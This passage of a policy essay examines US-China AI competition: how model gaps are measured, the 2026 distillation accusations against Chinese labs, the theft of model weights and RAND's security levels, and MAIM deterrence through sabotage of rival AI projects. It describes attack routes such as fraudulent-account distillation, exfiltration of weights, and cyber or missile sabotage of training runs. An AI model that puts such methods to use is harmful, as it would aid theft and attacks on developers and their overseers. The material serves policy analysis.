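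Later evidence mostly supports Moorhead. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that a joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. By late November the estimated gap was back to as much as nine months. K3 was still a strong model, and a country can be months behind overall while leading in something many customers want.

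Alarm about K3 was useful to some of the people who spread it. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* mentions a columnist's view that Chinese advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies by strengthening the case against regulation. The US Air Force similarly stood to benefit from alarm about the missile gap.

Moonshot didn't say what hardware it had used. According to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips, and neither company had publicly addressed the allegation by late July. By then, Americans could judge a new Chinese model much faster than in January 2025, but they still couldn't say with confidence how its makers had built it.

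### Released and unreleased models

Anyone can test a released model, but the apparent size of a gap between models depends heavily on how the tester expresses it. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena's main ranking and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford's AI Index called this a gap of 2.7%, as Heffernan reports. The percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Even models that are months apart can score this close together if most users ask questions that both can answer well.

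Open weights make testing easier. American researchers can download K3, run it on their own machines, and examine or modify it without Moonshot's knowledge. The US government has sometimes been slow to do such testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. That was more than eight months after R1, a delay about as long as the American lead that the evaluation was meant to measure.

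The centre's duties now include assessing foreign models and the state of international competition. The Cipher Brief suggests going further, with a national centre for "techno-economic intelligence" and annual public assessments of important technologies. A centre with enough technical staff could have explained V3's training costs to officials within days. Annual reports would be less useful, because the models in them could be a year old by the time they appeared.

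Testing a developer's public models can't show what it is keeping back. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months anyone who judged the company by its public models would have underestimated it. When R1 appeared, people compared it with o1, although OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 a month earlier. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, R1 scored about 16% and that early version of o3 scored at least 76%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version that did worse on the puzzles, so a rival testing only public models could never have measured the earlier one.

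These cases became known because OpenAI chose to disclose them, so they can't show how large the gap usually is. ChinaTalk's allowance of two months for American labs is only a rough average. The gap may also change with policy. ARY News reports that the Trump administration delayed the release of top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 because it feared they would help hackers. Such a delay makes public models a poorer guide to internal ones for everyone, including Beijing.

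Less is known about what Chinese labs hold back, though leaks occasionally help. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed Huawei's systems and his own company's computing resources in unusual detail. Such leaks can reveal things that satellites and benchmarks can't. Liang's claims still needed checking against technical papers and supply-chain data, since a founder may exaggerate in private too.

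Research papers also show who does the work. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution used the author lists on DeepSeek's papers to trace the careers of about 200 contributors, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. The finding was informative because many Americans had assumed that China depended on people trained in the United States, but it doesn't show what these researchers will discover.

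### What governments learn from companies

American officials get much of their information about AI from the companies that build it. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Because the summaries cover risk, officials can't necessarily judge from them how far ahead a company is.

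Officials also depend on companies to find out what China is doing. In principle, cloud providers know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say, and King knows of no provider that reports this to the government. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring providers to identify foreign customers, as banks do. Such a rule could probably do more than satellite pictures to narrow estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent, although customers could still hide behind shell companies, as chip smugglers have.

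The companies' evidence about distillation is in the same position. They can see suspicious patterns in their own logs, while the government mostly can't.

The Cipher Brief argues that rules meant to restrain spying also make it harder for American intelligence analysts to talk to US companies. Analysts must clear onerous bureaucratic hurdles first, because their agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. Loosening the rules would give analysts access to people who understand the technology. It would also bring them closer to companies that profit when the government believes a rival is catching up, so the agencies would need enough expertise of their own to challenge the companies' claims.

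China's government can probably get information from its own companies more easily, since it can demand their cooperation. That information may still be inaccurate, because a company that wants subsidies or government contracts has reason to exaggerate how well its models or chips work. Chinese officials may have no better way of checking than American ones.

### What each side can see of the other

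American companies are fairly open about hardware and secretive about models, while Chinese companies are closer to the reverse. In its filing to sell shares to the public, SpaceX stated that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. American local governments put building and air-quality permits online, often with blueprints. A Chinese analyst can read all of this for free. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose how many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) their best models have, and the analyst can study those models only by asking them questions.

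An American analyst can look up K3's size, about 2.8 trillion parameters, and download the whole model. Finding out what chips Moonshot trained it on is much harder, partly because American export controls give Chinese companies a legal reason to hide their hardware. American policy has probably both slowed China's progress and made it harder to measure.

Hardware is the better guide to the future, since a data centre under construction now will train or run models that don't exist yet. On public evidence alone, China may therefore be better placed to project American capacity a year or two ahead, and Americans may be better at judging what China has already achieved. Both governments also have secret sources, which could change this comparison completely. ChinaTalk says it hopes Washington has a better estimate of China's compute than ChinaTalk can produce from public information.

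China has not so far been able to catch up by using what it can see of American hardware. Knowing the exact number of chips in Colossus 2 doesn't help a country that can't make or buy enough of them. American companies have probably gained more from being able to download Chinese models, since they can study K3's design and borrow anything useful, but they were already ahead.

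## Copying and stealing from AI developers

An AI developer that is behind can copy a rival by training its own model on the rival's answers (distillation), stealing the rival's weights or research ideas, or hiring the rival's staff. Distillation is the best documented of these methods because it leaves records on the rival's servers. In 2026 it became a major dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

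### What distillation gives the copier

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case of distillation in 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation lets a lab that is short of chips pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

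Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation could bring a lab close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, although it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation also needs little data. About four billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese startup MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

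The copy (the student) is usually weaker than the original (the teacher), especially if it is much smaller. When researchers distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. A student also can't learn from answers that its teacher refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than American models at hacking tasks.

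Distillation mostly helps in an early stage of training, when a model learns by imitating good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, argues in *How distillation is used today* that imitation is only the start of a long process. A lab still has to build thousands of practice tasks and pay for the chips to run them. Distilling from the strongest model also often doesn't give the best results. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

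### The accusations of 2026

As early as 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy ordinary users.

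On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and described distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They thought China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

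The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, published a report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They drew on classified briefings and company documents, but also on the September advisory, so their report is only partly independent confirmation of the advisory.

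The committees also found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Copying goes in the other direction too. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Anysphere openly copied published weights, whereas Chinese labs are accused of using false accounts and breaking terms of service.

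Beijing rejected the accusations as unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

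Their defence is partly right. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But this does not justify using thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban. Some Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed, since Reuters reports that they have asked their own regulator for guidance.

### How much of the narrow gap it explains

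An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it would not greatly hamper Chinese labs.

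These claims are partly about different things. Most of a Chinese lab's progress could come from its own training even if most of the months it gained on the leaders came from distillation.

Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3, which would make the advisory less damaging than it sounds. Moonshot could have collected answers from Fable 5 without gaining much from them. American companies can count the answers that distillers take, but they can't see how much those answers improve the distillers' models.

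In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert gives other reasons for the narrow gap. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, not months, so comparing public models makes the gap look smaller than it is. Z.ai is also very good at training models. It said that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, used the same base model as its predecessor with much more training on practice tasks. It may have bought some of those tasks from American companies, which have begun selling them to Chinese labs.

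Release delays affect the estimate that IFP made and ChinaTalk used. If America's advantage in compute should give it a 13-month lead and the measured lead is seven months, six months need explaining. But if American labs' unreleased models put them another two months ahead, as ChinaTalk assumes, only four months need explaining. Chinese engineering skill might account for some of those, which would leave less to attribute to distillation.

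Anthropic reported the 90 to 99% fall in harvested data in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026. It had made Claude's private reasoning harder to extract and, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, banned tens of thousands of accounts. These defenses provide a rough test of whether distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up. If it is, and if other American developers protect their models equally well, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year.

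In late November, Tom's Hardware was already linking a wider gap to the distillation crackdown and export controls. That was probably too soon to judge the crackdown's effect, since labs could keep using answers they had collected earlier. Washington was also tightening its chip restrictions that autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights of a leader's model gives the thief the model itself, while distillation produces an imitation of it. The thief would still lack the know-how to train the next model, and may lack the chips to make full use of the stolen one.

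Running one copy of a stolen model takes relatively few chips. If the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, like K3, and each takes up one byte, about 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as researchers, would take far more chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could run roughly a tenth as many copies.

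The best-known leaks of weights involved people who already had access to them. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. A state that stole the weights of a top American model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a famous case is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

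The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that he presumed all American AI labs were fully penetrated and that China was downloading their research and code every night. He gave no evidence of such downloads. The distillation campaigns are some evidence against his claim, because a company that had Claude's weights would have little need to question Claude through thousands of fake accounts. But China's intelligence services could have stolen the weights without sharing them with Chinese companies.

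*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, described 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security for judging how well a developer protects its weights. The first level would stop amateurs, the third most criminal gangs, and the fifth most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought the fifth level was years away and that developers would need government help to reach it.

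Developers have since tightened their security, but their stated aims still fall short of the highest level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security measures with its Claude Opus 4 model. They were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were ten megabits a second, the model in the example above would take about 26 days to copy, which would give the company time to notice. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended roughly RAND's fourth level for a model that could fully automate AI research. These are the companies' own descriptions and targets, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

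Attackers have also become better equipped since 2024. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Z.ai's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But developers can use similar models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and American developers have better models, so it is hard to say whether attackers or developers have gained more.

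### Ideas and people

A research idea is much smaller than a set of weights and can be nearly as useful to a rival. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months. In another case, cited by Epoch AI, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Neither case required theft, because once rivals learn that something works, they know where to spend their effort.

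A rival can get the details from stolen files. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. His files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, which would have helped a rival build the systems for training models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual.

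The theft of ideas is the hardest kind of copying to detect. If a Chinese lab publishes a method that an American lab has been using in secret, the Chinese lab may have stolen it, heard gossip about it or invented it independently. But ideas alone don't save a lab much of the work. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They evidently haven't been able to skip the trial and error.

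Hiring is usually legal and easy to see, and it is the best way to get knowledge that nobody has written down. So far, though, the movement of staff has mostly helped the United States. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Prominent exceptions include the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, according to Qian, and have fewer chips for researchers to experiment with.

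American companies also compete for one another's staff, and sometimes accuse departing employees of taking company secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

### Whether a copier can get in front

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 depend on what they measure. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek's best model on a range of tests. One of Epoch AI's comparisons covers all open-weight models, and the leading ones are mostly Chinese. The House committees' example concerns a single skill.

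| Comparison | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Building hacking tools, September 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee) | About 5 months |
| Chinese and American models, November 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months |

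In all of these estimates, the follower is behind the leader. Copying alone can at best let a follower catch up, and Epoch AI doubts that a lab with far less compute could do even that. A lab that fully understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep working during that time.

Anthropic has spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

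Copying can still help a follower win a narrower contest, such as the website-building leaderboard that K3 topped in July 2026. K3 ranked third in the world on an index of general ability that month, but fell to ninth by September as American companies released new models. A developer that lets others pay for the failed experiments can also charge less, so it might win customers without having the best model. If it took enough customers from the leader, the leader would have less money to stay ahead.

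Anthropic, an American company, is probably the most successful case of catching up through any of the four channels. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by July 2026 its Fable 5 was at the top of the general index with OpenAI's best model, ahead of K3. The founders brought knowledge that would have been hard for a spy to steal, but they also raised billions of dollars and bought enormous amounts of compute. Equally talented people without the chips would probably have stayed behind.

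### Copying a model that does research

Copying would become less useful if the leading company's models started doing most of its research. A company with more chips could run more copies of its best model as researchers, which would help it build the next model sooner. It could also keep its best models to itself, so rivals would have nothing recent to distil. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could extend the company's lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

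In the earlier example, the leader made 12 months of progress a year, the follower's own research added six, and copying closed the gap at a rate of 0.5, which left the follower 12 months behind. If automation doubles the leader's speed and nothing else changes, the formula for a copier's gap gives 36 months of progress at the old pace, which the leader now covers in 18 months. If the leader also hides its models and this halves the rate of copying, the follower ends up three years behind.

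Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that stolen weights would be worth far more once models could do AI research. His worst fear was that China would steal such a model just as progress was about to accelerate, and use it to speed up its own work even if it had been far behind.

In the example, suppose the thief's research also doubles in speed, from six months of progress a year to 12, while copying continues at its original rate. The gap returns to 12 months, so the theft cancels the leader's gain from automation but leaves the thief behind. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would probably speed up less, because it could run fewer copies of the AI. The thief could overtake the leader if it had more compute, or if the leader slowed down for long enough.

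A stolen model would also go out of date faster if the leader were producing a much better one every few months. The thief would have to improve the stolen model quickly or break in again, and each new attempt would give the leader another chance to notice.

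## Deterrence and agreements that depend on watching a rival

A government that cannot catch up with a rival's AI by copying it might try to slow the rival down. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence on this possibility, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In theory, no state will bid for AI dominance because each can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

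### The case for MAIM

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. MAIM rests on the premise that a state with a monopoly on it could dominate all others, perhaps by developing weapons that neutralise their nuclear forces. Rivals would see a project to gain that monopoly as a threat to their survival. MAIM also depends on rivals noticing the project in time and being able to disable it with cyberattacks, or with missiles if those failed. A state that expected rivals to do this would have little reason to start such a project.

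MAIM depends on rivals noticing an AI project in time, which requires more intelligence capacity than nuclear deterrence does. In the Cold War, each superpower could wait for an attack and then retaliate, because its sensors would detect a missile launch. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know what an incomplete project will soon be able to do. In Endsley's terms, the government must get comprehension and projection right as well as perception.

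Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. For example, a nuclear strike is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison because MAIM depends on preventing a project, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that prevention does not require retaliation or a known culprit. That answers several of the seven points, but it makes the intelligence problem harder, because a state needs earlier and better information to prevent a project than to retaliate for one.

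Hendrycks and Khoja say states should watch for what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Today, by contrast, AI helps people do the research.

### What a government would have to see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four problems with watching for a rival's superintelligence project. One is that governments may watch the wrong things. They can track chips, data centres and total compute, but a new algorithm or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much. Arnold cites the surprise over DeepSeek, a weaker example than it looks because DeepSeek had already published most of the relevant facts. Still, satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, and recursive self-improvement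 might look like any other heavy use of chips.

A breakthrough could also happen before anyone outside had a clear picture of it, a worry David Abecassis shares in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. Whether it is enough depends on how long a rival takes to detect the recursion and then respond. For example, a rival that needs three months to detect a recursion, two to convince its leaders and two to carry out the sabotage could stop one that takes eight months, but not one that takes six.

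Arnold also points out that AI development is spread over many companies and sites. He counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and thinks China has the easier task because security at American labs is so lax. Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. That would help a spy agency locate the chips, but not work out which of a dozen companies is about to automate its research.

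Arnold's last objection is that the spying itself could start a conflict. A spy who can judge a project's progress can probably also steal from it, so the victim can't tell whether the spy came to watch or to steal. States would respond with more secrecy, and might spread false information to make themselves look weaker than they are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the danger, but a state that has promised to sabotage threatening projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing.

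Uncertain intelligence about a rival can lead to a false alarm or a missed threat. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States attacks because it mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. In his example of a missed threat, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new kind of model, and China gets superintelligence first.

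False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings even with a good warning system. Suppose a rival makes a dangerous attempt in one out of every 20 quarters. The system catches nine in ten attempts and raises a false alarm in one in ten of the quarters without an attempt. Over 200 quarters it would give nine correct warnings and 19 false ones, so about 32% of its warnings would be correct. That is still above the 30% threshold at which the government in the earlier example of preventive war would attack. Arnold argues that if each side knows the other might reason this way, each has a motive to strike first.

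Abecassis thinks the main flaw in MAIM is that nobody can monitor the line that rivals are not supposed to cross. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work grows gradually, so a government may be unable to identify the day a recursion began. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They also can't easily avoid the line, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

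Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter a rival without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. A state can also use a first, minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. However, a cyberattack that blacked out the United States would be obvious to both sides, unlike a gradual change in who writes a company's code. Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear threat to argue the opposite, that if it deters cyberattacks, it should also deter China from using one to sabotage an American AI project.

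Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can observe these fairly well, as Epoch AI's estimates show. But many large data centres only serve customers, so a ban on large data centres would also stop a lot of harmless and useful AI. Governments would also have to revise the rule whenever engineers learned to do more with fewer chips.

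Leaders would also have to believe their analysts about the stakes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones, and note that spies and military hackers prepare for sabotage anyway. They probably do, but a plan to sabotage a data centre is useless unless the country's leaders see a reason to approve it.

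### What sabotage can do

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of those it could have damaged. An attack on a developer's chips could also miss many of them, since they may be of several types and in several places. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were also sceptical in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr, summarising their objections, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

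They also raised a problem with the logic of the threat. A state that gives up its project loses roughly as much as it would if rivals sabotaged the project, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that rivals can reserve the worst sabotage for the most dangerous methods, so a state that avoided a recursion could keep its other AI projects. But this works only if rivals can tell from outside which methods a project uses.

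If the threat of delay isn't enough to deter a rival, states might also threaten to attack other targets, such as power grids or military bases. Abecassis thinks MAIM would tend to drift toward such threats and become much more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues fear that constant scrutiny and doubt would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Sabotage could still change who wins a race, which copying alone usually can't. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and both sides make 12 months of progress a year. If both lose a third of their progress to sabotage, the gap stays at eight months. But if the follower can find the leader's projects while its own stay hidden, only the leader slows down, and the follower gains four months a year and catches up after two years. By the counterfactual test, the difference in what the two sides could see would have decided the race.

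RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the American and Chinese choices as a game. In its simplest version, the economies would grow fastest if both sides cooperated, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike each make the competition less stable when added to the model.

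### When only one side can see

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that hiding an AI project as thoroughly as possible could backfire on the leading country. If China can spy on an American superintelligence project, it can steal the research and keep pace. If it can't, it may attack the project because it has no other way to protect itself.

They see only three ways to avoid this dilemma. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project altogether, but they think the project's size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

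The choice is not quite as stark as Katzke and Futerman suggest. A rival government could learn everything about an American project by spying and still lack the chips to keep up. A government that can't spy might decide that a superintelligent rival is less frightening than a nuclear war. The United States knew very little about the Soviet bomb project in the late 1940s, but Truman did not attack it. However, he didn't believe the first Soviet bomb would let Moscow dominate America, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume superintelligence would bring that kind of power.

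A side is most tempted to strike early when it believes the winner will take everything and has given up on other methods. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. It wouldn't need good intelligence to attack, because a government that doesn't know what a data centre is computing can still find it on a satellite picture and bomb it. Poor intelligence may therefore make an attack cruder without making it less likely.

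The side that cannot see its rival's projects might harden its own instead. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could protect its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI was. China would then be unable to see much either, and would lose its monitoring advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could interpret such hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance, and that it would take money and time away from research.

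Some RAND researchers favour resilience for a different reason. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to survive an attack on its AI industry, so that rivals gain less by launching one. Mazarr proposes something similar, along with better intelligence on Chinese AI and a public promise not to attack it. He expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which a rival could seize control. That is the weakest part of his case, since AI that does its own research could make the steps come much faster. Still, hardening a data centre years before a crisis should alarm a rival less than hardening it during one.

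The remaining choice is to accept a deal that leaves the rival ahead. A state is in a weak bargaining position if it can't see its rival's work but knows its own is exposed. Yet it also couldn't check whether the rival was complying with the deal, so it would probably want to inspect the rival's projects before agreeing to anything.

A follower that can steal the leader's model weights has less need to attack the leader. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing weights could count as maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, a leader with imperfect security loses some of its lead but may be less likely to be bombed.

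### What simulation games have found

Nobody has fought over superintelligence, so researchers use role-playing games to study how people might act. In one game, Intelligence Rising, teams make decisions for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 its organisers described patterns from 43 games over four years. Players tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and interruptions to chip supplies slowed AI but didn't stop it. Players also made international agreements, but these were often fragile.

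Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence for their dilemma, because teams that were falling behind regularly went to war with the leader. The organisers thought a real government in that position would probably feel justified in attacking too, unless a treaty already protected its independence. However, these teams knew they were losing, so the games don't show what a side would do if it couldn't tell who was ahead.

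Abecassis reports on two newer games, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on the AI 2027 scenario. The American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he cautions that he has taken part in only a limited number.

RAND's exercises come closest to testing what players do when they lack information. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond after someone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). The answers depended on how much time participants thought the country had, which in turn depended on what each of them took AGI to be. Those who believed AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted more aggressive action, even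 if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. All the participants had received the same scenario, so better information about the rival would not necessarily have led them to agree.

Games like these are weak evidence of what real governments would do. The players risk nothing, and many of them already have strong views about AI. The organisers decide how fast the technology improves and how likely a theft or a missile strike is to succeed, so a finding that sabotage only slows AI may partly reflect the rules. The organisers also decide what the characters want. One game in the AI Futures Project's series assumed a competent Chinese government that would tolerate neither American dominance nor a serious risk of human extinction. Players could learn what such a government might try, but not whether the real Chinese government fits that description.

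To measure the effect of intelligence, researchers would need to run many matched games and hide the rival's progress in half of them. If hiding it raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 30% to 50%, they would need about 93 games of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is about 186 games in total, more than four times the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Games may be most useful as a source of ideas, such as a reaction that planners hadn't considered.

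### Inspection by agreement

States could also let each other monitor their AI projects, which could change whether they build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. But if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would hold back.

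They call this a trust dilemma, because each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game RAND's model starts from, each side would rather race (or sabotage) even if it were sure the other was holding back. Monitoring can be enough to solve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state must also be able to punish a rival it catches cheating.

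Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could be far from perfect and still be enough. Suppose, adapting their figures, that each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But their argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, so holding back alone might be a catastrophe. If holding back alone is worth −100 instead of 0, the chance has to be above about 93%. How good the monitoring must be therefore depends mostly on how much a state would lose by holding back while its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is even harder when rivals can conceal their best models.

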